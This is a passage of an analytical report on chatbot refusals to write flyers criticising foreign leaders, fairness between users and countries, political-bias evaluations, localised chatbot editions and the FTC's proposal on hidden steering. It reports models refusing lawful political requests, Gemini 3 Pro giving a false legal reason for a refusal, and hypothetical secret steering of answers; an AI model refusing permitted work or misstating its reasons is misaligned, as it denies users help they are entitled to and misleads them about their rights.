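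The flyer about the Thai king is a less clear case. If a model refuses to write it because it learned from accounts of prosecutions in Thailand that such criticism is dangerous, Thai law has had an effect in Brisbane. But nobody removed the criticisms from the model's training text, so the effect differs from cuts that carry over into a translation. The model is like an Australian printer who reads about the prosecutions and wrongly concludes that he shouldn't print the flyer either. Thailand's law is part of the reason he refuses, and a government that punishes critics does want people to be afraid. Many people would accept this as censorship by proxy, though it depends on the printer's mistake as well as on the law.

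Taiwan has no ban in force on criticising President Lai, so a model that refuses to write a flyer about him can't be extending one. To the user, though, the refusal looks the same as one about the Thai king. Showing censorship by proxy therefore requires evidence of what caused a refusal, even though the company need not have intended to censor. The Board couldn't determine what caused the refusals, so its results give good reason to suspect censorship by proxy but don't establish it for any particular model.

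The word "proxy" can also mislead. A proxy at a shareholders' meeting has agreed to vote on someone's behalf, so readers may assume that the Thai government recruited the AI companies. The Board says only that Thai law may have affected their models. Writers who use the term should make clear that it doesn't imply an agreement.

### When a company finds out

Any company in the Board's study that was unaware of the pattern has been able to learn about it since July 2026. The Board asks AI companies to "identify, report and remedy" the unintentional learning of restrictive speech laws. Suppose a company reads the report, confirms that its model won't criticise the Thai king, and leaves the model as it is. That company has made a decision and can no longer say it didn't know, though knowing about an effect isn't the same as intending it.

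If you tell the neighbour that her lawnmower drowns out your conversation every Saturday and she carries on, she becomes inconsiderate, but she still only wants to cut the grass. She would be a censor if, after finishing, she kept the engine running because she disliked what you were saying.

The company's reasons matter in the same way. It may have tried to fix the refusals and failed, or decided to wait for its next model because retraining the old one would cost too much. Good or bad, these reasons have nothing to do with the content of the flyer. The model could instead have refused to criticise King Charles and agreed to criticise King Vajiralongkorn. If the company would have fixed that within a week, cost probably isn't the real reason for the delay. If it leaves the Thai refusals in place because they might please officials in Bangkok, it has adopted them, and they are censorship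 under Messina's definition from then on.

A more conscientious company might investigate, conclude that the flyers could get protesters in Thailand arrested, and keep the refusals for that reason. It would then be withholding content it considers dangerous, which is also censorship under Messina's definition, though possibly justified, like cutting the bomb-making scene. If a competitor's model behaved identically but the competitor had never investigated, nobody could call it a censor, so a test based only on intention would give companies a reason not to investigate.

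A company's duty to investigate its chatbot's refusals therefore can't depend on whether they already count as censorship. The Board bases this duty on the UN Guiding Principles, which also cover harm that a company didn't intend. A company can be at fault just for choosing not to find out whether the refusals cause harm.

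## Whether unequal treatment of countries is unfair without being censorship

A company that finds its model will write a flyer criticising King Charles but not one criticising King Vajiralongkorn could make it write both or refuse both. Either change would end the unequal treatment, but only the first would get the person in Brisbane her flyer. Unequal treatment and restriction are therefore separate complaints, and a company can fix the first by making the model more restrictive.

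### Two users and two leaders

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) traces the principle of treating like cases alike to Plato and Aristotle, who held that equals should be treated equally, but people who are not equals need not be. The principle doesn't specify which cases are alike, so someone who thought slaves were naturally inferior could accept it and still keep slaves.

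The philosopher John Broome gives a more exact account, in which fairness is about claims. You have a claim to something if someone owes it to you in particular, not merely if your having it would do some good. Broome thinks fairness requires people to satisfy claims in proportion to their strength, so equally strong claims call for equal treatment. *How to be absolutely fair Part I* (Wintein and Heilmann, 2024) illustrates this with Romeo, who owes 20 to one creditor and 60 to another but has only 40 left. The two claims are equally strong, so he could fairly pay half of each debt, 10 and 30. But by Broome's formula it would be just as fair to pay a quarter of each, 5 and 15, and keep the other 20.

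Broome doesn't think that Romeo should keep the money. Piller explains in *Treating Broome Fairly* that Broome separately requires people to satisfy claims and to satisfy them proportionally, and that only the second requirement belongs to fairness.

Suppose Amir and Bea both live in Lisbon and pay for the same chatbot. Amir asks it for a flyer criticising leader A, and Bea asks it for one criticising leader B. Both flyers are legal in Portugal, and the requests differ only in the leader.

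| What the chatbot does | Equal treatment? | Flyers written | Complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes both flyers | Yes | 2 | None |
| Refuses both | Yes | 0 | It is restrictive |
| Writes only Amir's | No | 1 | It is unfair to Bea, even if the company owed neither of them a flyer |

Broome would call the equal refusal perfectly fair. In a passage that Piller quotes, Broome allows that people who each get "none at all" of a good still get the same amount of it. This is comparative fairness, which requires only that people with equal claims get equal treatment, however much or little they receive.

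The last row is harder to defend on Broome's theory, which only covers claims. If the company owed neither Amir nor Bea a flyer, the theory doesn't seem to apply to Bea. In *On Fairness and Claims*, Tomlin (2012) argues more generally that the theory can't guide us when we hand out things we don't owe anyone. He discusses a divorced father who leaves his younger daughter out of a trip to the zoo. The girl next door isn't going either, but the daughter seems to have a complaint that the neighbour lacks. Bea is like the daughter because she and Amir are both customers, while someone who has never used the chatbot is like the girl next door.

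Wintein and Heilmann's idea of a notional claim, a claim to a share that depends on other people's claims, could explain Bea's complaint. In their example, two people work on a joint project worth 20, one for one day a week and the other for three. The first should get 5, but we can only work that out if we know how much the other worked. Similarly, Bea may have no claim to a flyer as such, but she may have a claim to whatever help the company gives customers who make the same sort of request, so once it helps Amir, it owes her a flyer too.

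They also disagree with Broome about the equal refusal. They think some claims are absolute, like a creditor's claim to full repayment, and that leaving such a claim unsatisfied is unfair no matter how anyone else fares. If the company had promised its subscribers help with political writing, refusing both would be unfair to both. Their formula puts absolute claims ahead of proportion, which implies that if the company couldn't help both, helping one would be fairer than helping neither. So the equal refusal in the table is fair only in the comparative sense.

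Broome's main argument for his theory is that it explains why people use lotteries. When only one of two people with equal claims can have something, a lottery gives them equal chances even though it can't give them equal results. Chatbot refusals are also partly a matter of chance. In the Oversight Board's study, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote only some of the flyers about the Japanese and Turkish leaders, and more of the Japanese ones, so people who wanted a Turkish flyer didn't even have the same chance as people who wanted a Japanese one. But a lottery is second best, and it makes sense only when there isn't enough to go round, which isn't the case here because the company can provide both flyers.

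A chatbot can be restrictive without being unfair in this sense. If several governments pressured a company into stopping its chatbot from criticising any head of state, Amir and Bea would get the same refusal, and Messina would call it censorship. A chatbot can also be unfair without censoring anyone. Suppose the company had flyer templates for only ten countries, and the chatbot refused Bea's request because leader B's country wasn't among them. She would get less than Amir for the same subscription, even though nobody had objected to her message.

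### Whether equality adds anything

The law professor Peter Westen thinks we could drop the idea of equality altogether. In *The Empty Idea of Equality*, he argues that we can't apply the rule that like cases should be treated alike until we have used some other value to decide which people are alike and how to treat them. Once we have decided that, the rule adds nothing. Burton, in *Comment On "Empty Ideas"*, quotes Westen's conclusion that statements of equality "necessarily collapse into" simpler statements of rights.

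By Westen's argument, Amir's flyer has no bearing on whether the company wronged Bea. If every customer has a right to help with lawful political writing, the company wronged her by refusing, and it would have wronged her just as much if Amir had never existed. If no customer has that right, the company did nothing wrong.

Chemerinsky (1983), in *In Defense of Equality*, replies that Westen has shown only that equality is not enough by itself. He argues that we still need equality because no other concept expresses the idea that treating people differently matters. He adds that Westen keeps the idea of equality under another name.

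Bea's case supports Chemerinsky. A follower of Westen could say that she has a right not to lose out because of which leader she criticises. But we can only tell whether the company respected this right by looking at what it did for Amir, so the right is itself comparative. The claim of the person who is due 5 from the joint project is comparative in the same way.

Westen's argument is still useful against vague accusations. A critic who complains that a chatbot treated two countries differently has to explain in what respect the countries were alike, since some differences are appropriate, such as those between two presidents' biographies. A critic who believes that the company owes everyone help should say so, because the company can satisfy a complaint about unequal treatment by refusing everyone.

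### Equal refusal

Refusing everyone seems a perverse way to satisfy Bea. Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, explains why some egalitarians have trouble saying so. Those he calls Telic Egalitarians believe it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. If all sighted people went blind and nobody who was already blind gained anything, Telic Egalitarians would have to accept that the world had become better in one way, though much worse overall. Parfit calls this the Levelling Down Objection. By the same reasoning, they would have to see something good in a company's decision to stop writing Amir's flyer, even though Bea would still have nothing.

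Deontic Egalitarians avoid the objection. They think inequality is unjust when it results from wrongdoing, but they don't think it is bad in itself. They can therefore hold that the only reason to remove it is to help the people who are worse off. Bea could then demand a flyer but could not demand that Amir lose his. This fits most complaints about chatbots, because a person who objects to the Thai refusal usually wants the Thai flyer and would gain nothing from a rule against flyers about King Charles.

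Equal refusal can be worthwhile when the people affected are competing. Piller points out that each of two competing firms might prefer a public resource to go to neither firm rather than to its rival. The same applies to elections. If two candidates for mayor ask a chatbot for attack leaflets and it writes only one, the candidate it refused is worse off than if it had refused both. Leaders A and B aren't running against each other, so Bea gains nothing when Amir is refused too. The objection to levelling down is therefore stronger for differences between countries than for differences between parties in one election.

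Parfit also considers inequalities that nobody intended. In his example, we are about to share out some resources equally when a gust of wind distributes them unequally. If we wanted equal shares only to avoid favouritism, we have no reason to redistribute, because nobody was showing favouritism. A company might likewise argue that it has no reason to correct a refusal it never meant to train into its model. But the gust is over, while the company's model still answers requests every day. Parfit mentions another view on which equality is the default, so anyone who gives one person more than another needs a moral reason. On that view, a company that knows about the difference and keeps selling the model has to explain why Bea should get less.

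### Selective restriction in free-speech law

Under American free-speech law, some unequal restrictions are unconstitutional even when the government could have restricted everyone. In *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a city ordinance against symbols, such as burning crosses, that arouse anger on the basis of race, colour, creed, religion or gender. The Court assumed that the ordinance covered only "fighting words", a kind of insult that a city may ban. But the majority held that the city couldn't ban fighting words only on certain subjects, partly because this would let one side of an argument use insults that the other side could not. The selection was objectionable even though nobody had a right to use fighting words, just as Bea may have had no right to a flyer.

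That rule binds governments, but the Supreme Court's discussion of social media in *Moody* suggests that a company may be free to choose among views. The reasoning behind the rule still shows why uneven treatment makes people suspect censorship. A city might ban all posters to reduce litter, but that is almost certainly not why it would ban only posters against the mayor.

A comparison between countries is stronger evidence of unfairness, but weaker evidence of censorship, than a comparison between views of one leader. If a chatbot writes flyers praising leader B but refuses to write flyers criticising him, it is selecting between views about him, and someone may have wanted that. If it criticises leader A but not B, it treats the same kind of view differently depending on the target. That discredits some excuses, such as the company's claim that its model never attacks politicians, but the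 difference might still come from ignorance about B, fear for Bea's safety or a missing template.

### Who has the complaint

A company may reply that it owes nobody equal help. A graphic designer who makes posters against one president doesn't have to make them against another. But companies that sell general-purpose chatbots have made this reply harder to use. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says the company wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) says ChatGPT shouldn't have political bias in any direction. Customers who rely on these statements can reasonably expect equal treatment, whether or not the law requires it. That expectation is clearest for opposing political sides, since neither company promised to treat every country alike.

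A rule can apply to everyone and still burden only a few. If a canteen serves meat with every meal, all its customers get the same menu, but the vegetarians go hungry. Even if the company owes its customers equal treatment, it could argue that it treated Bea equally, since it would also have refused Amir a flyer against leader B and would have given Bea one against leader A. But few people in Lisbon want a flyer against leader B unless they or their families come from his country, so the refusal mainly affects exiles and emigrants, who have the best complaint of unfairness.

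Leader B's critics may lose something even if they never use the chatbot, because their cause will get fewer flyers than that of A's critics. The company has no dealings with them, so it is hard to see what claim they have against it. Mill's argument that silencing people harms public discussion explains their loss better than an argument about fairness does.

News coverage sometimes treats the leaders as the victims. Euronews' *AI chatbots more likely to criticise Western leaders than authoritarian ones* (2026) described the Oversight Board's results this way, although the Board's permissive countries were not all Western and included Japan and Taiwan. The UN Human Rights Committee lists heads of state among the people whom anyone may legitimately criticise, so a leader might well resent being easier to mock than another leader, but the chatbot isn't denying him protection he is owed. A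 candidate for mayor whose rival gets more help has a much better complaint, since she could lose the election because of it.

### Differences that justify a different answer

Leaders' records differ, so an accurate chatbot will describe some more harshly than others. If leader A has jailed his rivals and leader B has not, criticising them equally would be false balance. Fairness requires the same standard of evidence for both. A chatbot that mentions A's prisoners on the word of one newspaper shouldn't require a court judgment before it mentions an abuse by B. If a model has learned little about B, it may have to say less about him, but it could still help a user with criticisms that the user supplies.

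Local law justifies a difference in treatment only where that law applies. Thai law gives a company a reason to treat a user in Bangkok differently from one in Brisbane, but not to treat two users in Brisbane differently because one wants to criticise the Thai king and the other the British king.

Danger is more complicated, because it isn't clear what users have a claim to. Piller describes the same problem in medicine. Young patients have stronger claims to scarce treatment than old ones if patients have a claim to a reasonably long life, but age makes no difference if they simply have a claim to treatment. Likewise, the risk Bea runs doesn't weaken her claim if it is to the flyer she asked for, but it might if her claim is to help that serves her interests.

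Other considerations could make her claim stronger than Amir's. Suppose leader B controls his country's newspapers and leader A does not. B's critics then have fewer other ways to be heard. If that strengthens their claims, proportional treatment would mean giving them more help than A's critics get. The Oversight Board found the opposite, with more refusals when the criticism was aimed at restrictive governments.

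Appeals to danger can also be circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Rousseau's objection to people who mistook inequalities produced by society for natural ones, then used them to justify the institutions responsible. A company would reason in a similar circle if it decided that people should get less help criticising leader B because he makes criticism dangerous by imprisoning his critics. Still, the danger is real, and Bea can be arrested even though the law is unjust.

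A chatbot can warn a user about danger and still leave the decision to her. Suppose Bea asks for help planning a protest in leader B's capital, and Amir asks for help planning one in leader A's, where the police leave protesters alone. The chatbot helps both, but it tells Bea that police arrested people at the last three protests on the square she plans to use. She gets a different answer because her situation is different, and she can still go ahead. Giving Amir the same warning would make the answers more alike, but the warning would be false in his case.

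The warning would be unfair if it depended on whom Bea wants to criticise instead of on the risk. A tester could check this by asking about a rally in support of leader B in the same square. If the police break up every gathering that lacks a permit, both answers should mention that. If they arrest only B's opponents, only the protester needs the warning, and the answer should explain that the police take sides. A warning about B's police is also mostly irrelevant to a flyer Bea will hand out in Lisbon, unless she plans to visit his country or has relatives there. If the chatbot gives the warning instead of the help Bea asked for, it has refused her request.

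### National editions

National editions of a chatbot differ between countries by design. OpenAI (2025) announced in *Introducing OpenAI for Countries* that it would provide citizens of partner countries with versions of ChatGPT customised for their language and culture. It aimed to start with ten countries or regions. The announcement presented the programme as a democratic alternative to AI that authoritarian governments would use to consolidate power.

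In *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025), OpenAI promised that the settings individual users control may change how ChatGPT communicates facts but not the facts themselves. Its localisation rules applied the same distinction to countries in February 2026, allowing local versions to vary in tone but not in the substance or balance of facts. If the law requires ChatGPT to omit information, a notice must specify what type of information is missing and why, without disclosing it. Responses must also identify anything the company has added.

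Suppose OpenAI offered an edition in Varenia, and someone asked about the state-owned mine. The answer could be more formal than the Portuguese one and could give President Oru his full title. It could not move mention of the arsenic leak from the first paragraph to the ninth, since that would change the balance of the facts. If Varenian law banned reports of the leak, the answer might say, "The mine employs 4,000 people. Varenian law requires us to leave out information about its effects on the environment." Someone who lives by the river would not learn about the arsenic, but the notice would give her a reason to get her water tested.

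Varenian and Portuguese users would not get equal information under these rules. The difference would come from a law that binds the company only in Varenia, and the notice would keep the company from presenting a cut answer as complete. A critic could still call the law censorship and argue that the company should leave Varenia instead of obeying it, but she couldn't say the company had deceived anyone.

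Tone is harder to separate from substance than the rules suggest. An answer that calls the shooting of protesters a "tragedy" and one that calls it a "massacre" may report the same number of deaths, but they give readers different ideas of who was to blame. A government that couldn't get a fact removed from its country's edition of a chatbot might accept the gentler word instead.

OpenAI's promises about facts and notices cover only the services it provides directly to consumers. A shorter list of "red lines" applies to every deployment, including those for governments. OpenAI won't allow its models to enable persecution or mass surveillance, or let anyone use them for manipulation or to erode participation in civic processes. An edition that told Varenians the wrong date for an election would surely cross one of these lines, but an edition for government offices that left out the arsenic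 might not, and the promise of a notice might not apply to it either.

The one pilot named in OpenAI's rules is a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that follows the local curriculum. Estonia has a free press, so the rules are easy to keep there. The Emirati government edition that Albergotti reported would be a much harder test. OpenAI published no test results with the rules, so readers must rely on its assurance that localised versions follow them. Outsiders could put the same questions to the local and global versions and have people who know the country compare the facts, their order and the notices. But they would need access to both versions, which a government might not grant for a chatbot that only its officials use.

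A company can also keep one chatbot for everyone and block an answer only for users in a country whose law forbids it. Social media companies do this when they withhold a post in only one country, and OpenAI's reported plan for its global ChatGPT in the Emirates is similar. The block has to be in a filter or instructions that depend on the user's location, not in the model's training. If AI companies handled Thai law this way, the person in Brisbane would get her flyer. Anyone could also find the restriction by asking the same question from two countries.

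Local blocking does nothing for the person in Bangkok, who may need the help more. It also makes restriction easier for governments, which could ask for a block without annoying anyone abroad. But it applies a law only to the people bound by it, so the Board's complaint of "censorship by proxy" no longer holds.

### What tests of even-handedness measure

The companies' own fairness tests mostly compare political sides, not countries. Anthropic published one in November 2025 that uses pairs of requests on the same topic from opposing positions, such as one about Democratic healthcare policy and one about Republican healthcare policy. The test used 1,350 pairs across 150 topics and nine types of task, including persuasive essays, stories, jokes and assessments of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers.

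To count as even-handed, a model had to help with both requests and give similar depth, engagement and evidence to each. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would earn a low score. This standard demands more than comparative fairness, which a model could satisfy by refusing both requests. Anthropic also measured how often answers acknowledged opposing views and how often models refused.

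| Model | Even-handedness score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Refusals were uncommon. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 3% of requests, Claude Opus 4.1 refused 5%, and Llama 4 refused 9%, the highest rate of the six models. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, in 46% of its answers. Acknowledging them less often isn't necessarily a fault, since a user who asks for a persuasive essay may not want opposing views in it.

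Anthropic was using its own model to grade its own models, so it also had GPT-5 grade some of the answers. The two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% agreement among human graders in a similar exercise. The two models differed most over Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one answer looked helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Llama 4's low score therefore depends partly on whether a grader treats a two-sided answer as a refusal. Anthropic also gave Claude, Grok and Llama their system prompts but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without one, and it had found that system prompts can appreciably change how even-handed a model is.

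A month earlier, OpenAI had published a test that varied how politically loaded the user's question was, rather than comparing requests for opposite things. The Decoder reports that the test used about 500 prompts on 100 political and cultural topics. Each topic had five versions, ranging from emotionally charged conservative wording through neutral to emotionally charged liberal. One charged liberal prompt asked why the country was funding "racist border militarization".

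GPT-5 generally stayed neutral when the question was neutral or only slightly slanted. On charged questions, it sometimes showed moderate bias by offering personal opinions, covering only one side or amplifying the user's rhetoric. Strongly liberal questions produced more bias than strongly conservative ones, though the gap seemed smaller than in the older models GPT-4o and o3.

The news article *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* also reports that OpenAI measured 30% less bias in its GPT-5 models than in earlier ones, and estimated that under 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The second figure is a poor measure of bias in political answers, because most people use ChatGPT for other things. If one response in a hundred concerned politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones.

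Anthropic has continued to test for political bias. A 2026 system card, a document that reports a new model's test results, has a section on this and another on election integrity.

Both companies' tests draw mainly on American politics. OpenAI took many of its topics from the platforms of American parties, and Anthropic acknowledges that it did not assess international political contexts. The next table shows why this matters, using three invented models asked for flyers praising and criticising leaders A and B.

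| Model | Praises A | Criticises A | Praises B | Criticises B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Third | Yes | No | Yes | No |

If researchers tested only requests about leader A, the first two models would get perfect scores. The first avoids leader B altogether, while the second protects him from criticism, which is much more suspicious. The third treats the two countries identically and favours both leaders. Researchers would need to test requests about both leaders to tell the three models apart.

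Results for real models also suggest that a model that does better on one kind of fairness doesn't necessarily do better on the other. On Anthropic's test of even-handedness, Llama 4 Maverick had the lowest score, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%. But in the Oversight Board's study, the gap in refusal rates for criticism between restrictive and permissive countries was 30 percentage points for Maverick and 43 points for Sonnet 4, the predecessor of Sonnet 4.5. The comparison is rough, because Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 are different models and the two studies used different requests, but it is enough to show that a high score on American topics is not evidence that a model treats critics of every government alike.

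Translating the American prompts wouldn't solve the problem. The two large American parties publish their platforms, which gives researchers two developed positions to compare. In Thailand the law forbids people to publish much of the case against the monarchy. A researcher would have less material for that side, and a model may have learned fewer arguments for it, so its essays for and against the monarchy could differ in quality even if nobody had trained it to favour the king. The researcher could collect the missing arguments from exiles, but their aims may differ from those of the opposition at home.

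## Hidden steering and government attempts to correct it

A chatbot that wrote flyers about every leader equally readily could still mislead users about where its answers come from. Someone who asks whether a mine is safe probably assumes that the answer reflects the chatbot's information about the mine. If the mine's owners paid the chatbot's developer to make the answer reassuring, she is mistaken about why she got it, and she might have ignored it had she known. She could complain of deception even if every user got the same answer and nobody had suppressed a fact.

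### Deception as a separate wrong

The table separates this complaint from censorship and unfairness, using invented cases and Messina's definition of censorship.

| What happens | Censorship? | Unequal treatment? | Deception? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several governments press a company to stop its chatbot from criticising any head of state. The company agrees, and tells customers so before they sign up. | Yes | No | No |
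| Mining firms secretly pay a company to put jobs first in every answer about any mine. The answers still describe the pollution. | No | No | Yes |
| A chatbot has flyer templates for only ten countries. It refuses to write a flyer about leader B and claims that it never criticises politicians. | No | Yes | Yes |

If the last chatbot had mentioned the missing template, it would still have treated the user worse than someone who wanted a flyer about leader A, but it wouldn't have misled her.

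A false reason for refusing does harm of its own. When Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's lèse-majesté law to a user in Australia, she could have concluded that writing the flyer herself would be a crime. Even when a chatbot is right to refuse, as when someone asks how to build a bomb, it shouldn't claim that a law forbids the explanation if no such law exists.

In everyday speech, deceiving people usually means intending to mislead them, but a chatbot can give a false reason that nobody at the company intended. Consumer law focuses more on the effect on the customer, which is one reason the American government has turned to it.

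### What the Federal Trade Commission proposed

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the main American law against deceiving consumers. In July 2026, after two orders from President Trump, it proposed applying that law to hidden steering of AI systems.

Trump signed the first, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", in July 2025. It covers the models that federal agencies buy. *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), a joint filing by those two digital-rights groups and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), quotes the order's list of objectionable ideas, among them "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". Suppliers can meet one of the order's requirements by disclosing a model's system prompt. The groups accept that this order may be lawful, because a government can generally decide what speech to adopt when it spends its own money.

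The second order, in December 2025, concerned products that companies sell to everyone, so the government was now acting as a regulator rather than a customer. When the FTC (2026) announced the proposal, it explained that Trump's order had directed it to address state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs of AI models".

In its proposed policy statement, the FTC concludes that consumers expect AI systems to be accurate unless a company tells them otherwise, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*. Companies market the systems as tools for solving problems, so in the FTC's view they have told consumers, explicitly or implicitly, that the systems produce the best output they reasonably can. People also trust these systems with questions about health, money and relationships, and one developer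 found that users accept answers without checking them over 90% of the time.

Steering means deliberately directing a system towards objectives that users neither asked for nor expect. The FTC's main example is a developer who secretly trains a model to distort its answers to factual questions so as to correct "historical injustices". A company might also steer because the public objects to politically sensitive answers, or because it wants to advance its own policy preferences. Hallucinations, which are false statements caused by a model's technical limits, don't count as steering.

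The FTC then applies its usual test, under which a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and is material, meaning that it matters to the consumer's decision, according to Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services* (2026). The company's motive is irrelevant. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* adds that the agency has to weigh harm against benefits to call a practice unfair, but not to call it deceptive. A company therefore couldn't defend a hidden objective by showing that it did more good than harm.

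A company could defend itself by telling users clearly and conspicuously that its system puts certain objectives ahead of their requests, since they would then no longer expect their requests to come first. A line in the terms of service wouldn't be enough, and the notice has to be more prominent the further the system departs from what people expect. Steptoe notes that the FTC gives little guidance about what would suffice.

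Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act discourages outputs that could have a disparate impact, meaning that they leave one group worse off even if nobody intended it. The FTC thinks this could push companies to make their systems less accurate without telling customers. A company couldn't excuse that deception by pointing to Colorado's law, and the FTC also claims that federal law overrides the state's wherever the two conflict.

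The FTC published the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on July 7 and took comments until July 31 (FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026)). The entry gives no effective date. It may not change even if the Commission later adopts a final version as a separate document, so anyone who cites the policy as law should first check for a final version.

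The FTC's examples concern American politics, but its theory would also cover some of the refusals that the Oversight Board suspects. If a company secretly trained its model not to criticise the Thai king so that it could do business in Bangkok, that would be steering, and an American customer who asked for a flyer could say that the company had misled her. If the refusal were an accident of safety training, the theory probably wouldn't apply, because nobody would have chosen the objective.

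### The best defence

The most persuasive defence of the idea comes from Bilal Sayyed, who wants the FTC to rewrite the proposal. Sayyed, a former director of the agency's Office of Policy Planning, is now a lawyer at TechFreedom, a think tank that opposes the proposal. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026) agrees that people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know when a company has designed it to pursue objectives materially different from the ones they expect. He also supports the FTC on motive, fine print and separating design choices from hallucinations.

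Paid search results are a useful comparison. The FTC has long held that a search engine may deceive people if it doesn't tell them which results are advertisements. Even *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026), which argues that most of the proposal is unconstitutional, accepts that a chatbot may deceive a user if it recommends a product because of a hidden financial interest. A defender of the proposal can ask why a hidden political interest should be different. Someone who asks a chatbot whether the water near a mine is safe to drink has as much reason to care if the chatbot's developer shaped the answer to please a government as if it did so to please an advertiser.

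In *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), another supporter, calls the FTC's proposal "an important step" but complains that it overlooks foreign governments. FDD wants chatbots to label answers that rely heavily on state media from adversaries such as China, Russia and Iran. It argues that a label wouldn't require anyone to decide whether the material was true. Labeling would address some inherited slants that no company intended. It is practical when a chatbot searches the web and can list its sources. It is much less practical when the influence comes from training text, because a model blends too many documents for anyone to trace most answers to a few of them.

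### What the critics dispute

Several critics doubt the problem exists. Keith Fentonmiller, writing for Techdirt, points out that the FTC doesn't identify a single false advertisement or deceived consumer. According to Sayyed, the FTC's main evidence that companies secretly train models to distort facts is one news article about an employee's remarks. The Oversight Board has better evidence that models behave in ways users wouldn't expect, but it can't show that anyone steered them.

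Sayyed also thinks the FTC merely assumes that companies made the promise they are accused of breaking. Slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" are too vague for a customer to rely on. The finding that people rarely check answers shows that they rely on chatbots, but it doesn't show what they believe about how companies train them. They may expect a chatbot to balance accuracy against safety, legality and tone, and the FTC concedes that pursuing several objectives will often match what consumers expect. The FTC could settle the question by surveying consumers.

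Sayyed also objects that the FTC applies its principle to only one side. Its examples of steering include "equity" and "left-wing ideology", while a footnote exempts limits imposed for cybersecurity and refusals to produce content that the First Amendment doesn't protect. Hidden safety rules and hidden political rules can both frustrate users. He argues that a company should have to disclose both or neither, unless consumers expect one and not the other.

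The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives a recent example in its *Public Comment re Federal Trade Commission Request*. When Anthropic re-released Claude Fable 5 after the government had blocked it, the company added filters that send some requests to less capable models. Cato argues that this would appear deceptive under the proposal because users get worse answers than they asked for. The cybersecurity exemption might cover some of those requests, and Anthropic could fix the problem by telling users about the switch. But the example shows that companies often have good reasons for not giving users the most complete answer.

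In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center disputes that correcting bias makes a system less accurate. Suppose a company trains a hiring tool on the records of an employer that spent years rejecting qualified women. The tool may predict whom the employer would have hired but be poor at finding people who can do the job. Correcting its bias against women could make it more accurate at identifying qualified applicants.

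Some critics of Colorado's approach also have reservations about the FTC's. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, agrees in *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) that conflicting state laws are a problem, since companies generally can't build fifty versions of a model. But it wants the agency to deal with those laws narrowly and avoid "algorithmic speech policing". Sayyed argues that if disclosure cures deception, Colorado's law doesn't conflict with the federal ban on deception, because a company can follow the state's law and tell its customers that it does.

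### Whether a state that punishes slant becomes the censor

The most serious objection is that the FTC would be doing what it accuses companies of doing. Critics could set out the argument like this:

1. To punish a company for slanted answers, officials have to decide which answers are slanted.
2. To decide that, they have to compare the answers with ones they consider accurate or balanced.
3. On contested political questions they have no neutral answer to use, so the comparison will reflect their own views.
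4. Companies will change their answers to avoid punishment.
5. A government that makes people change what they say about politics because it disapproves of the content is censoring them.

Szóka and colleagues defend the first two steps by arguing that the FTC can't police claims of accuracy without policing the accuracy of the content. In 2004 the agency's chairman, Timothy Muris, declined to investigate whether Fox News' slogan "Fair and Balanced" was deceptive, because he saw no way to judge the slogan without judging the news coverage. Encyclopedias have also promised impartiality for a century without the FTC checking their articles.

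But officials can test some promises without judging political content. If a company advertises that nobody pays to influence its answers, an investigator can check its financial records. Sayyed would limit the policy to claims that can be verified, such as whether a system consulted the sources it named or followed a stated constraint. The first two steps therefore apply to a rule against slant but not to every rule against deception.

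The third step is most convincing for questions of judgement. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF argue that no unaltered model exists for the FTC to use as a standard, because developers must choose which answers to reward before a model is useful. They ask readers to imagine an agency ordering newspapers to drop their undisclosed ideological aims or print a prominent disclaimer. They also warn that a future Commission could use the same power against answers about climate science or vaccines.

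The third step is weaker for plain facts. Whether a mine leaked arsenic doesn't depend on anyone's politics, and a chatbot that hid the leak would be misleading by anyone's standards. It still matters who decides what is accurate, because if Varenia's government could punish inaccurate answers about its own mine, it could call the true answer inaccurate.

The fourth step is a plausible prediction. China's vague rules give companies a reason to block more than the government asks for, and the FTC admits in a footnote that the line between bias and its absence "may be difficult to draw". A policy statement doesn't have the force of law, so a company could ignore it and argue its case in court, but few want to be the first to try. The three groups cite a 1963 Supreme Court decision that a commission's nonbinding determinations can restrain speech if they are backed by the threat of legal action.

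If the first four steps are right, the fifth follows on nearly every definition of censorship, because the FTC would be a state body threatening legal action over content. In *Moody v. NetChoice* the Supreme Court had already rejected a state's interest in correcting the balance of private speech. This doesn't clear the companies, because a company can be wrong to hide a slant even when the government is wrong to punish it.

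### Whether requiring disclosure avoids the problem

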